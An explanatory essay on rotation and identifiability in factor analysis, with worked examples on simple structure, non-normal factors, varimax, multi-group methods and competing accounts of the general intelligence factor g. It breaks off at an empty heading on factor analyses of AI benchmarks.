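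Newer methods fall between exploratory and confirmatory factor analysis. They add a penalty on the sum of the absolute loadings during estimation, which pushes small loadings to exactly zero without the analyst specifying which ones. Like any rotation criterion, the penalty favors some solutions over others. Among the uncorrelated solutions of the six-test example, the one that follows Brown has the smallest sum of absolute loadings. It puts an axis straight through one cluster, but the penalty doesn't determine which cluster.

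### Rotations of a real battery

Karl Holzinger and Frances Swineford's 1939 study of mental tests, now a standard example, contains scores from 301 schoolchildren on 24 tests. In *An Integrated Framework for Assessing Interpretability in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, Bottazzi Schenone, Iannaccio and colleagues (2026) extracted four factors from these data (spatial, verbal, speed and memory) and compared ten rotations.

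They scored each rotation with an index, the square root of the average communality multiplied by a measure of how concentrated the loadings are. This measure is 1 if a factor loads on a single test and 0 if it loads equally on all of them. Rotation doesn't change the communalities, which average .460 here, so the scores differ only because of the concentration measure. For rotations scoring within 5% of the best, they also counted violations of five numerical rules modelled on Thurstone's, treating loadings up to .10 as negligible and loadings of at least .40 as substantial. The last column below gives the typical (root mean square) correlation between factors, derived from a measure of orthogonality they report.

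| Rotation | Index | Checks failed | Typical factor correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varimax | .440 | not scored | 0 |
| Oblimin | .483 | 10.8% | .31 |
| Geomin | .484 | 3.3% | .35 |
| Bentler | .488 | 14.2% | .42 |
| Infomax | .489 | 6.7% | .44 |
| Promax | .488 | 15.0% | .48 |

Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues recommend geomin, an oblique method that minimizes the sum of the geometric means of each test's squared loadings. A test adds almost nothing to this sum once one of its loadings is near zero. The five oblique methods differ very little on the index but much more in their factor correlations. A psychologist who wants to know how closely mental abilities are correlated could report .31 or .48 from the same data with the same fit.

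I would not read the index as evidence about the mind. In the six-test example it gives .51 to the correlated groups, .39 to the uncorrelated groups and 0 to the general factor and contrast, although a general ability is not hard to interpret. A formula that rewards concentrated loadings favors group factors over a general factor. Oblique methods also have an advantage on the index, because they can choose any orthogonal solution as well as many others.

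### Signs of a bad choice, and what to report

If an analyst forces correlated abilities to be uncorrelated, the correlation usually shows up as moderate positive loadings on the wrong factors. This could explain the loadings of .3 in the uncorrelated-groups solution. *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020) quotes a methodological review that found "little justification for using orthogonal rotation as a general approach" to simple structure. Starting with an oblique rotation has little downside, since uncorrelated factors will come out nearly uncorrelated. In Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues' analysis of 26 personality items from 2,794 people, for example, the factors correlated only weakly even when they were free to correlate, and varimax scored within 5% of the best method.

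Oblique methods can also impose simplicity where there is none. On chemical measurements of 178 wines, the rotation that Bottazzi Schenone and colleagues recommend fails 51% of their checks, and it ranks first only because the alternatives do worse. A battery can also have simple structure except for a few tests. In the geomin solution for Holzinger and Swineford's data, test 22 loads .38 on the verbal factor and .39 on the spatial one (ignoring the arbitrary signs), so a confirmatory model that fixed either loading at zero would misdescribe the test.

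A third sign is instability. Thurstone could compare the factor correlations in his battery of 21 tests with those from the earlier battery of sixty:

| Factors | Sixty tests | 21 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Number and reasoning | .24 | .54 |
| Memory and verbal comprehension | .08 | .39 |
| Space and verbal comprehension | .38 | .17 |

Different children took the two batteries, which may explain part of the change, but Thurstone attributed it to the small number of tests per factor. He explained that the tests' correlations with their own factors change much less because the cosine of an angle changes more slowly when the angle is small than when it is near 90 degrees. In his diagram, two factors move from a correlation of 0 to one of .40, and a test that correlated .90 with its factor still correlates .86 with it. So the grouping of tests is often trustworthy even when the correlations between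 factors are unreliable.

A report should therefore state the rotation method, its settings (the power in promax, γ in oblimin, the number of random starts), and whether a different criterion gives the same groups. It should also print every loading and every factor correlation, so that readers can compute any other rotation and check whether the conclusions still hold. Many published tables leave small loadings blank. Thurstone omitted those below .20 in his summaries, though he called the cut-off arbitrary and printed the full tables elsewhere. If the .3 loadings in the uncorrelated-groups solution are left blank, the remaining loadings imply a correlation of 0 between the two sets of tests, but the true correlation is .42.

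## Data that can single out one rotation

The choice of rotation is a convention only when the analyst has nothing but a single correlation matrix. Anderson and Rubin state that if the factors follow a normal distribution, or if the analyst uses only means, variances and correlations, no observation can distinguish a set of factors from its rotations. To single out one rotation from the data, the analyst has to add an assumption. The main candidates are that certain loadings are zero, that the factors are independent and not normally distributed, and that the same factors vary by different amounts in different groups of people.

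Koopmans and Reiersøl (1950) argued in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* that analysts should choose assumptions from prior knowledge of the subject, and possibly for simplicity, but not just because an assumption determines a quantity they care about.

### Zeros in known places

Sometimes theory implies that certain tests do not draw on certain factors. Anderson and Rubin give a condition under which this makes a factor's loadings unique apart from their scale and sign, even if the factors correlate. With m factors, at least m − 1 tests must have their loadings on that factor fixed at zero, and the loadings of those tests on the other factors must have rank m − 1.

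Suppose the three factors are reasoning, memory and speed. To fix the reasoning factor, an analyst needs two tests that require no reasoning. One memory test and one speed test are enough, because reasoning is the only factor on which both have zero loadings. Two pure memory tests won't do, because they would also have zero loadings on any blend of reasoning and speed.

Uncorrelated factors need half as many zeros, m(m − 1)/2 in total. *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models* (2025) shows exactly which patterns of that size single out one rotation. The most common is a staircase, in which the first test loads only on the first factor, the second test only on the first two, and so on.

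Rotation alone can produce the minimum number of zeros, which is why Anderson and Rubin call the staircase a "more or less arbitrary" device. Only zeros beyond the minimum can conflict with the data. If each test loads on only one factor, there are many such zeros, and *When it counts* cites a proof that three tests per factor are then enough to fix both the loadings and the unique variances, provided that no factor is a combination of the others. *Rotational Uniqueness Conditions Under Oblique Factor Correlation Metric* (Peeters, 2019) shows that Jöreskog's published conditions for correlated factors need amending to guarantee a unique solution.

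### Zeros in unknown places

Thurstone's simple structure makes a weaker claim, namely that there are zeros somewhere. Koopmans and Reiersøl point out that m − 1 zeros per factor in unnamed places never fix the loadings. Reiersøl (1950), in *On the Identifiability of Parameters in Thurstone's Multiple Factor Analysis*, studied what would, and Anderson and Rubin summarise his answer. Consider groups of tests with three properties:

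1. Their loadings have rank m − 1, so one factor (or one blend of factors) is absent from all of them.
2. The rank stays at m − 1 after the removal of any one test.
3. Adding any other test from the battery raises the rank to m.

Reiersøl assumed that each factor has at least m tests with a zero loading on it, and that these tests form such a group. This gives one group for each of the m factors. If the correlations also determine the unique variances, the loadings are unique if and only if the battery contains no other such group.

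With two factors, a group is a cluster of two or more tests with proportional loadings. The six-test battery has exactly two clusters, so the correlated-groups solution is the only one that meets Reiersøl's conditions. Adding tests 7 to 9, which load .4 on each of the two correlated factors, creates a third cluster, and the analyst can then run the axes through any two of the three. If the axes go through tests 1–3 and tests 7–9, the solution still has six zero loadings, but tests 4 to 6 load 1.41 on one factor and −.76 on the other. Most analysts would reject this solution because the loadings look odd, but the zeros alone don't rule it out.

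Reiersøl's conditions can pick out the wrong rotation when the true loadings contain no zeros. If the six scores came from two independent abilities that every test uses, the conditions would still pick out the correlated-groups solution, and the error would not show in the correlations, as with the confirmatory model.

The failure is easier to see when every test is a different blend of the factors, because no rotation produces the zeros. Thurstone drew a case like this, with points spread evenly inside a circle. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) quotes his comment that it "leaves one unconvinced, no matter where the axes are drawn". A rotation program still returns a solution, but it has many moderate loadings, and a different criterion or a slightly different sample can move the axes a long way. Another check, from Koopmans and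 Reiersøl, is to give the same people two batteries that share some tests. If the analyst has found the right rotation, the shared tests should have the same loadings in both.

### Why normal factors look the same from every angle

If a and b are independent normal factors with mean 0 and variance 1, the probability density of a person having a given pair of values is

(1/2π) · exp[−(a² + b²)/2]

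If two factors are independent standard normals, their joint density at the point (a, b) depends only on a² + b², the squared distance from the origin, which no rotation changes. A scatterplot of the two factors is a round cloud with no preferred direction. If the unique factors are normal too, the test scores are jointly normal, and their means and correlations describe their distribution completely, so the data contain no further information that could single out one rotation.

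Independent variables can have a joint distribution that looks the same after every rotation only if they are normal. Rohe and Zeng trace this result to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who used it in 1860 in his theory of gases. It implies that if independent factors are not normal, at least some rotations will change their joint distribution.

One way to see the difference is kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable with mean 0 and variance 1. It is 3 for a normal variable, and statisticians often subtract 3 to get the excess kurtosis, which is positive if extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution. Let a and b be independent, each with excess kurtosis 3 and therefore kurtosis 6. After a 45° turn, the first new factor is u = (a + b)/√2, and

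E(u⁴) = [E(a⁴) + 6E(a²)E(b²) + E(b⁴)] / 4 = (6 + 6 + 6)/4 = 4.5

The factor u and the other new factor, v = (a − b)/√2, both have an excess kurtosis of 1.5, half that of the original factors. They are still uncorrelated but not independent. Someone with an extreme value of a tends to have extreme values of both u and v, so u² and v² have a positive covariance.

| Angle of the turn | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° |
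|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis of each factor | 3 | 2.625 | 1.875 | 1.5 |
| Covariance between the squared factors | 0 | .375 | 1.125 | 1.5 |

For normal factors every entry in this table would be 0.

Nobody observes the factors, but the difference carries over to the test scores. If the common and unique factors are all independent, the covariance between the squared scores of tests i and j is

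2r_ij² + Σ_k κ_k λ_ik² λ_jk²

where κ_k is the excess kurtosis of factor k. In the six-test example, take two tests from different sets, which correlate .42. With normal factors, the covariance of their squares is .35 under any rotation. With an excess kurtosis of 3, it is .62 if the uncorrelated group factors are the true ones and 1.12 if the general factor and contrast are. The two solutions fit the correlations equally well, but only one of them can match this number.

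Non-normality can even determine loadings that the correlations leave open before any question of rotation arises. Two tests that correlate .48 and share one factor could have loadings of .8 and .6 or of .6 and .8. If the factor is skewed, so that its average cube is not zero, the average of x₁x₂² divided by the average of x₁²x₂ equals λ₂/λ₁. A ratio of .75 therefore means loadings of .8 and .6. Koopmans and Reiersøl proved the equivalent result for the slope of a line between two variables measured with normal errors. The variables' joint distribution determines the slope unless that distribution is normal. *Identifiability of a Linear Relation between Variables Which Are Subject to Error* (Reiersøl, 1950) gave necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying the slope and extended them to independent errors that need not be normal.

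### Independent component analysis

Researchers in signal processing turned this idea into a method called independent component analysis (ICA). In the standard example, several microphones record several people speaking at once, and the analyst has to recover the separate voices without knowing how loudly each microphone picked up each speaker.

The method relies on a theorem that Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich proved independently in the 1950s. If two weighted sums of the same independent variables are themselves independent, every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums must be normal. Suppose a and b are the true independent factors, and an analyst finds another rotation whose factors u and v are also independent. Unless the rotation only swaps the factors or changes their signs, u and v each contain some of a and some of b, so a and b must both be normal. If at least one of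 them is not normal, only the true rotation gives independent factors. In 1994 Pierre Comon extended the argument to any number of factors, showing that the mixing weights are unique, apart from the order, sign and scale of the factors, as long as at most one factor is normal.

Rohe and Zeng note that ICA results usually assume little or no noise, whereas unique factors can make up most of the variance of a mental test. Covariances between squared scores of different tests avoid this problem because independent unique factors contribute nothing to them.

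ICA assumes that the factors are independent, which is a much stronger condition than zero correlation. This excludes the correlated-groups solution from the start, so ICA is a poor choice for a battery of mental tests if the abilities behind it are correlated. Factors can also be uncorrelated but still dependent. For example, if some people's performance is erratic on everything, large values, whether positive or negative, will occur together on both factors.

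If the squares of the estimated factors remain clearly correlated at every angle of rotation, the factors are not independent. If the best angle differs between two halves of the sample, the factors are probably too close to normal to determine the rotation. For near-normal data, the standard error of a sample kurtosis is about √(24/N), or .35 for 200 people. If two independent factors each have an excess kurtosis of .3, a 45° rotation reduces it to .15, and the standard error is as small as that difference only in samples of over 1,000 people. Publishers of mental tests often convert raw scores to a normal scale, which removes much of the information that independent component analysis (ICA) needs.

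### When varimax estimates the true factors

Rohe and Zeng showed that varimax, the most popular rotation, can do the same job as ICA when applied to principal component scores. If the scores are uncorrelated and have equal variances, one of the two terms in the varimax formula is constant, so varimax maximises the sum of the scores' fourth powers, or equivalently their total kurtosis. In the example with a and b, the total kurtosis is 12 at the true rotation and 9 after a 45° turn.

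Their proof requires that:

- people (or documents, or whatever the rows of the data table represent) are independent draws from one distribution;
- the factors are independent of one another;
- every factor has a kurtosis above 3, the property known as leptokurtosis.

Given an unlimited sample, the rotation that maximises varimax then returns the true factors, apart from order and sign. For finite data, Rohe and Zeng prove that the estimated factor values converge to the true ones for every row, as long as the numbers of rows and columns grow together and the data table does not become too sparse. Because the number of columns must grow, the result suits tables of word counts but gives little assurance to a psychologist with 24 tests.

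Varimax also depends on the factors being leptokurtic, meaning that their kurtosis is above the normal distribution's 3. A uniformly distributed factor has a kurtosis of 1.8. Mixing two such factors with a 45° turn raises the kurtosis to 2.4, so varimax selects that angle, the worst possible one. For a factor that is either present or absent, varimax works only if fewer than about 21% or more than about 79% of people have it. Rohe and Zeng say that other ICA rotations would not need leptokurtosis.

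Rohe and Zeng also connect leptokurtosis with Thurstone's zeros. Any variable that equals zero with a probability above 5/6, but is not always zero, is leptokurtic (has a kurtosis above 3) if its fourth moment is finite. Thurstone recommended plotting every pair of factors and looking for "radial streaks", in which most points lie along two lines or near the origin. Independent normal variables can't produce these streaks, so Rohe and Zeng reinterpret his plots as a check for non-normality.

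They applied this check to a table recording which of 102,660 words appeared in each of 300,000 *New York Times* articles. They computed fifty components and discarded twelve that a few outlying articles dominated. A handful of outliers can also produce a very high kurtosis. They kept eight of the rest, whose plots showed clear streaks, and varimax lined the streaks up with the axes.

Independence fails in some obvious cases. If each person belongs to exactly one cluster, membership in one rules out membership in the others. The proportions of a document devoted to different topics are also dependent, because they must sum to 1. Rohe and Zeng handle the first case by not subtracting the column means, and the second by letting document lengths vary more than the usual topic model allows. Both methods require the analyst to know what kind of dependence to expect.

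Rohe and Zeng describe their result as "reversing nearly a century of statistical thinking". That is partly fair, since textbooks often present rotation as a matter of taste, but the result doesn't contradict Anderson and Rubin, whose argument covered normal factors or an analysis limited to variances and correlations. Later work has concentrated on how far the result extends. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) examines what happens as the kurtosis approaches 3 or the number of factors grows, and leaves open exactly where Varimax stops working. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) keeps the assumptions of independence and leptokurtosis but finds the factors one at a time.

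### Several groups or occasions

In 1944, the psychologist Raymond Cattell suggested a different source of information, which he called parallel proportional profiles. A researcher gives the same tests to two groups and assumes that the factors influence the tests in the same way in both, but that some factors vary more in one group than in the other. If loadings are expressed per standard deviation of the factor, each factor's loadings in one group are then proportional to its loadings in the other. The loadings of mixtures of factors generally aren't proportional in this way.

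Suppose two uncorrelated factors both have variance 1 in the first group, and variances of 4 and 1 in the second. After a 45° turn, the covariance of the new factors is half the difference between the old variances:

- first group: (1 − 1)/2 = 0
- second group: (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5

With data from the first group alone, the rotated factors fit as well as the originals. In the second group, each rotated factor has a variance of 2.5 and the two correlate .6. Only the original axes keep the factors uncorrelated in both groups.

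The six-test example shows the effect on the observed scores. The two uncorrelated solutions imply the same correlations in the first group, but if the first factor's variance rises to 4 in the second group, they imply different covariances between tests there:

| True factors | Two tests from 1–3 | Two tests from 4–6 | One test from each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated groups | 2.05 | .85 | 1.05 |
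| General factor and contrast | 2.08 | 2.08 | 1.92 |

The analyst has to use covariances on a common scale, because standardising the scores separately in each group would stretch each test by a different amount and distort the proportions. The factor variances must also change by different ratios. If both factors had a variance of 4 in the second group, every rotation would still fit equally well.

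Researchers can test the assumption that loadings are the same in both groups before choosing a rotation. Koopmans and Reiersøl describe a table, the reduced form, which expresses all the loadings relative to those of m reference tests. Rotation does not change this table, so if the loadings are equal in the two groups, the reduced forms must be equal too. When the reduced forms differ, it can be hard to find the test responsible, because a change in the loadings of one reference test may alter the whole table.

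The assumption that the factors are uncorrelated in both groups is harder to check, because with two groups some rotation always satisfies it. If the true factors were the turned pair, with a correlation of .6 in the second group, the analyst would still find the other pair, with variances of 4 and 1, and see no misfit. Factors can easily be correlated in one group but not in another. For example, if a school admits pupils on the sum of two abilities, the abilities will be negatively correlated among its pupils even if they are uncorrelated in the population. A third group provides a check, since usually no rotation makes the factors uncorrelated in all three groups unless the assumption is true.

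Three-way methods apply the same idea to the individual scores of people who take the battery on several occasions. They model each score as a sum over factors of (person's value) × (test's loading) × (occasion's weight). Joseph Kruskal proved in 1977 that this decomposition is unique under fairly mild conditions. With two factors, it is unique if the two factors' columns are not proportional in any of the three tables of values, loadings and weights. Occasion weights of (1, 1) and (2, 1) meet this condition, but (1, 1) and (2, 2) do not, for the same reason that equal variance ratios fail in Cattell's method.

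Rohe and Zeng describe how later researchers used this result for non-normal factors. If the factors are independent and skewed, averaging the product of every three test scores gives a three-way table with the same structure, and decomposing that table gives the loadings without any rotation.

Three-way methods assume that an occasion raises or lowers everybody's values on a factor in the same proportion. If practice raises some people's values by a larger proportion than others', the model is wrong, and the fitted solution sometimes contains two factors that are nearly mirror images, with huge values that almost cancel.

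## Judging whether test scores show a general factor

Mental test scores seldom contain the extra information that could single out one rotation, so the long dispute over Spearman's g has been about correlations that several sets of factors reproduce equally well.

Psychologists agree that test scores correlate positively with one another, a pattern they call the positive manifold. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) writes that the first principal component of a test battery typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance. He distinguishes this statistical regularity, psychometric g, from psychological g, a single capacity that would explain why the tests correlate.

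A large first component is weaker evidence for a general factor than it may seem. When every correlation in a table is positive, the first component has a positive weight for every test, whatever produced the correlations. Suppose three verbal tests correlate .58 with one another, as do three spatial tests, but each verbal test correlates only .10 with each spatial test. The first component still accounts for 41% of the variance, which is within the typical range, although the two groups have very little in common.

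### From one factor to a hierarchy

Spearman treated overlaps between specific factors as exceptions, but as test batteries grew, researchers found more and more groups of tests that broke the tetrad rule.

Thurstone dropped the general factor. In *Primary Mental Abilities* (1938), he analysed 56 tests taken by 240 students, rotated uncorrelated factors towards simple structure, and found separate abilities such as verbal comprehension, number, space, memory and reasoning. He also objected that an unrotated first factor is only an average of whatever tests the researcher included.

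The six-test example supports this objection. Its unrotated general factor loads .707 on every test. If the analyst adds three more tests like the first three, the loadings rise to .74 for tests of that kind and fall to .66 for the others. The abilities haven't changed, and the correlated-groups solution keeps its loadings of .762 and its factor correlation of .724.

Spearman reanalyzed Thurstone's correlations in 1939 and again found g, as expected given that factors can be rotated freely. Their views moved closer once Thurstone let his factors correlate, and in his 1941 study he extracted a general factor from the correlations among them.

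Most psychologists in this tradition now accept the resulting compromise, in which tests load on group factors and the group factors load on g. In *Human Cognitive Abilities*, John Carroll (1993) reanalysed more than 460 data sets and arranged the results in three layers, with narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has learned) in the middle, and g at the top.

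### Splitting a test's variance between g and its group

In 1957, John Schmid and John Leiman published a method for converting a hierarchy of this kind into loadings of the tests on g itself. In the six-test example, each test loads .762 on its group factor, and the two group factors correlate .724. The conversion takes three steps:

1. Treat the group factors as if they were tests that share one factor, g. Their loadings on g must multiply to .724, so if they are equal, each is √.724 = .851.
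2. Multiply the two loadings that connect a test to g. The test's loading on g is .762 × .851 = .648.
3. Find what is left of the group factor. Since g explains .724 of its variance, .276 remains. Rescaling this remainder to a variance of 1 gives a new group factor, uncorrelated with g, on which the test loads .762 × √.276 = .4.

Two tests from the same group then correlate at .648² + .4² = .58, and two tests from different groups correlate at .648² = .42, as before. The general factor explains 42% of each test's variance, and the group factor explains 16%.

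The conversion produces three factors, although two are enough to reproduce the table. Each test's loading on g is 1.62 times its loading on its own group factor, so the extra factor adds no information about the correlations.

Step 1 also involves an arbitrary choice. The single correlation between two group factors doesn't determine their loadings on g, and the same problem arises when two tests share one factor. The loadings could be 1 and .724 instead of .851 each, which would make g identical to the first group factor. Tests 1 to 3 would then load .762 on g and have no separate group factor, while tests 4 to 6 would load .551 on g and .525 on their group factor. Brown read his battery this way when he took the perceptual cluster as g.

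Three group factors remove this ambiguity. If they correlate .56, .48 and .42, their loadings on g must be .8, .7 and .6, by the same formula used for three tests. A fourth group factor would let researchers test whether one g is enough. Researchers who want to measure g therefore need a battery that covers several abilities, not just many tests.

### How much of a total score comes from g

IQ is based on a total over many tests, so it matters how much of that total reflects g. Zinbarg, Revelle and colleagues (2005), in *Cronbach's α, Revelle's β, and McDonald's ωH*, use a measure called omega hierarchical for this share:

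ω_h = (Σ_i λ_ig)² / Var(total)

Here λ_ig is the loading of test i on g. For the six tests, the variance of the total is the sum of the six variances plus twice the sum of the correlations:

6 + 2 × (6 × .58 + 9 × .42) = 20.52

The six loadings of .648 add up to 3.89, whose square is 15.12, so ω_h = 15.12 / 20.52 = .74. The group factors contribute 2 × (3 × .4)² = 2.88, or 14%, and the unique factors contribute the remaining 12%.

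Researchers far more often report Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability that depends on the average covariance between tests. It is .85 here, but it doesn't separate the general factor from the group factors. For example, twenty tests in two unrelated groups of ten, with correlations of .58 within each group and 0 between them, have an alpha of .88, although they have no general factor and ω_h is 0. Zinbarg and colleagues warn that scale developers who report only alpha may leave out important information about what their scale measures.

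Omega hierarchical is only as secure as the solution that supplies the loadings. For the same six tests, different solutions give very different shares:

| Solution | Loadings on the factor in question | Share of the total's variance |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated groups | .7 and .3, or .3 and .7 | .44 for each factor |
| General factor and contrast | .707 on all tests | .88 |
| Schmid–Leiman, equal loadings in step 1 | .648 on all tests | .74 |
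| Schmid–Leiman, g identical to the first group factor | .762 and .551 | .76 |

The unrotated general factor has the largest share because it includes variance that belongs to the group factors in the other solutions. The two Schmid–Leiman results differ very little, so an analyst who accepts the hierarchy can estimate g's share of the total fairly well without knowing exactly where g lies.

### Gould's argument from rotation

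In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould attacked Spearman's g, which he identified with the first principal component. He pointed out that Thurstone's rotation spreads the same variance over several separate abilities, leaving no general factor. He argued that g can't be a real thing in the head if a change of axes that loses no information can make it disappear.

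The mathematics is correct, but rotation does not remove the correlations that g is supposed to explain. In the six-test example, the analyst can eliminate the secondary loadings of .3 only by letting the factors correlate .724. An analyst who wants Thurstone's simple structure therefore has to accept correlated factors, and g can again be proposed to explain why they correlate.

Gould knew about this second-order g and replied that it usually accounts for only a small part of the information in a battery. Its share is not small in the six-test example, but that example is invented, and Holzinger and Swineford's battery gives a more realistic figure. If the group factors all correlate equally, g's share of a test's communality equals that correlation. Typical correlations for this battery range from .31 with oblimin to .48 with promax, so g would account for roughly a third to a half of the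 common variance. Gould's complaint is fair to the extent that the figure depends on the rotation, but g is not negligible under any of these rotations.

The solution with two independent abilities and no g still fits the six tests. If it is right, someone should be able to write tests that each draw on only one ability, and tests of different abilities would correlate zero. The six tests can't show whether this is possible. In 1941 Thurstone picked tests partly for purity, and their factors were still correlated. This is evidence for something that all the tests share, though not necessarily for a single ability.

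### The same g from different batteries

Thurstone's objection that the general factor depends on the choice of tests can be checked directly. In *Just One g*, Wendy Johnson and colleagues (2004) used data from 436 adults in a Minnesota study of twins reared apart. The adults had taken the Wechsler adult intelligence scale, the Comprehensive Ability Battery and the Hawaii Battery, whose designers had different ideas about which abilities matter. The researchers modelled a general factor, g, at the top of each battery and estimated the correlations between the three g factors at .99, .99 and 1.00.

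These figures are correlations between g factors, not between IQ scores, and they are estimated from correlations between tests in different batteries. Suppose a test in one battery loads .8 on that battery's g, and a test in another battery loads .6 on that battery's g. If the tests share no group ability and the two g factors are identical, the tests should correlate .8 × .6 = .48. If they correlate only .36, the g factors would correlate .36 / .48 = .75. Total scores on two batteries correlate less than their g factors because each total also contains group and unique variance.

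Johnson, Jan te Nijenhuis and Thomas Bouchard (2008) repeated the study in *Still Just 1 g* with about 500 Dutch seamen. The men were similar in age and had a somewhat narrower range of ability than the Minnesota sample. They took five batteries, which included many tests of perception and dexterity but few verbal tests. The correlations between g factors were all at least .95, except those involving the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which were as low as .77. That test consists of four similar reasoning tasks, so its general factor probably includes some ability specific to such tasks.

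The two studies answer Thurstone's objection well as long as a battery is broad. They don't show that a hierarchy with g at the top is the right model, because the researchers included a g in their model of every battery before comparing them. Test designers also share many assumptions about what counts as a mental ability, so a g that extends to five batteries might not extend to music or social skill. A correlation of 1.00 between g factors doesn't show what causes them either, since a rival theory without a unitary g also predicts it.

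### Thomson's bonds

Godfrey Thomson first showed in 1916, using dice, that overlapping influences could produce Spearman's hierarchy of correlations without a general factor. In his mature theory, the mind contains a very large number of small elements, which he called bonds, and each test draws on a random sample of them. He deliberately left open whether a bond was an inherited trait, a piece of knowledge or a habit of thought.

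Suppose there are N uncorrelated elements with equal variance, and test i uses a proportion p_i of them. Its score is the sum of Np_i elements. If the samples are independent, tests i and j are expected to share Np_i p_j elements, and their correlation is

r_ij = Np_i p_j / √(Np_i × Np_j) = √(p_i p_j)

The four-test example follows exactly if the tests use 64%, 49%, 36% and 25% of the elements, which are their communalities. With 10,000 elements, the expected overlaps are:

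| Tests | Elements used by each | Elements shared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 6,400 and 4,900 | 3,136 | .56 |
| 1 and 3 | 6,400 and 3,600 | 2,304 | .48 |
| 1 and 4 | 6,400 and 2,500 | 1,600 | .40 |
| 2 and 3 | 4,900 and 3,600 | 1,764 | .42 |
| 2 and 4 | 4,900 and 2,500 | 1,225 | .35 |
| 3 and 4 | 3,600 and 2,500 | 900 | .30 |

Real random samples would not overlap by exactly these numbers. The correlation between tests 1 and 2 would typically vary between draws by about .004 with 10,000 elements and by about .04 with 100. Thomson concluded that g was "a mathematical, not a psychological phenomenon".

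Tredoux, who sides with Spearman, objects to this conclusion on two grounds. He argues that chance alone doesn't produce the pattern, because the proportions are properties of the tests and play the same role as loadings on g. He also argues that any element that can contribute to every test is already a piece of general ability, so Thomson has only divided g into small parts.

Both points have some merit. The theory does assume a common pool of elements, because there would be no general factor if verbal tests drew on one pool and spatial tests on another. The sum of all N elements also behaves exactly like g. Its correlation with test i is √p_i, or .8, .7, .6 and .5 for the four tests, and subtracting what it predicts from each test's scores leaves the tests uncorrelated.

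But the theories differ about causes. For Spearman, g is one thing that affects every test, whereas the sum of Thomson's elements is only a summary of many things that can change separately. Tredoux adds that Thomson's theory does not explain how the mind would divide a problem among its elements, and notes that the psychologist Arthur Jensen thought the theory too vague to be directly falsifiable.

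Thomson's theory also predicts Johnson's results. If a second battery samples the same pool, test i in one battery correlates √(p_i p_j) with test j in the other. The two general factors are then the same sum of elements, so they correlate 1.00.

### Abilities that help each other grow

In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed that the positive manifold develops during childhood because abilities support one another. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an explanation, for instance, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out the meaning of a new word. They called this mutualism, after the relationship between species that benefit each other, and borrowed their equation from population ecology:

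dx_i/dt = a_i x_i (1 − x_i/K_i) + a_i Σ_j M_ij x_i x_j / K_i

Here x_i is the level of ability i, a_i is its rate of growth, and K_i is the level it would reach without any help. M_ij is the strength of the help that ability i gets from ability j. Growth stops when

x_i = K_i + Σ_j M_ij x_j

Suppose four abilities have independent limits K_i with equal variance, and every M_ij is .2. Solving the four equations gives each adult ability as 1.25 times its own limit plus .42 times the sum of the other three limits. Any two abilities then correlate .67. A single factor with loadings of .82 fits these correlations perfectly, even though no single cause produces them. If every M_ij is .1 instead, the correlations fall to .27.

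Unlike g and Thomson's bonds, mutualism predicts that initially unrelated abilities will become more strongly correlated as they develop, so the general factor should grow with age.

### Tests that share a bottleneck

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory, published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's. They propose that each test item draws on several mental processes. Some are specific to a type of material, such as words or shapes, and others are executive processes, such as keeping attention on the task and holding information in mind. Different tests use overlapping sets of executive processes, which makes their scores correlate.

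Thomson's elements add up, but Kovacs and Conway's processes can limit one another. Strength in one verbal process can make up for weakness in another, but not for poor attention. As a simplified example, the chance of solving an item could be the product of two probabilities, one for the executive processes and one for the verbal ones. Someone with .9 on both solves 81% of such items. Someone with .3 on the executive processes and .9 on the verbal ones solves 27%, and perfect verbal skill would raise this only to 30%.

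Process overlap theory therefore implies that fluid reasoning tests, which rely heavily on executive processes, should have the highest loadings on g. It also implies that correlations between tests should be stronger among people with lower scores, because executive limits hold them back more often. Studies have found both patterns, but Spearman had already reported that g matters less at high ability, so neither pattern is strong evidence against his view. If all the executive processes were a single capacity, the theory would become a theory of g.

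### Evidence that could separate the accounts

One set of correlations cannot distinguish these accounts, because all of them can produce a good one-factor fit. They differ in how test scores should respond when something changes. In the four-test example, an intervention that raised g by half a standard deviation would raise the scores by .40, .35, .30 and .25 standard deviations, in proportion to the tests' loadings.

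| Account | Expected result of training that improves one ability |
|---|---|
| Spearman's g | Other abilities stay the same, unless the training raised g itself |
| Bonds | Tests that use the trained elements improve |
| Mutualism | Other abilities grow faster afterwards |
| Process overlap | Gains are wide if the training reached an executive process, and narrow otherwise |

Rogier Kievit and colleagues (2017) tested mutualism on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took tests of vocabulary and matrix reasoning twice, about a year and a half apart. People who started with higher scores on either test gained more on the other. A mutualism model described these changes better than a model in which g drove them. However, the study was observational, so a third influence, such as better schooling, could have helped people who were already ahead on either test. Two tests are also very few for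 modelling g.

Gilles Gignac (2014) tested the prediction that g grows stronger with age, using the normative samples of intelligence tests. He found that its strength stayed roughly constant from age two and a half to ninety. This is a problem for simple versions of mutualism, although abilities might interact mostly in the first years of life, before anyone can test them well.

Education provides another test. Stuart Ritchie and colleagues (2015) studied 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and ten cognitive tests at age 70. After adjusting for childhood scores, people with more education did better on some of the later tests, and a model with direct effects on those tests fitted better than one in which education worked through g. Thomson's theory predicts this result, but it is also compatible with g if schools teach particular skills without changing general ability.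 An experiment that improved one ability and then tracked all the others for several years would give more decisive evidence.

### Factor analyses of AI benchmarks

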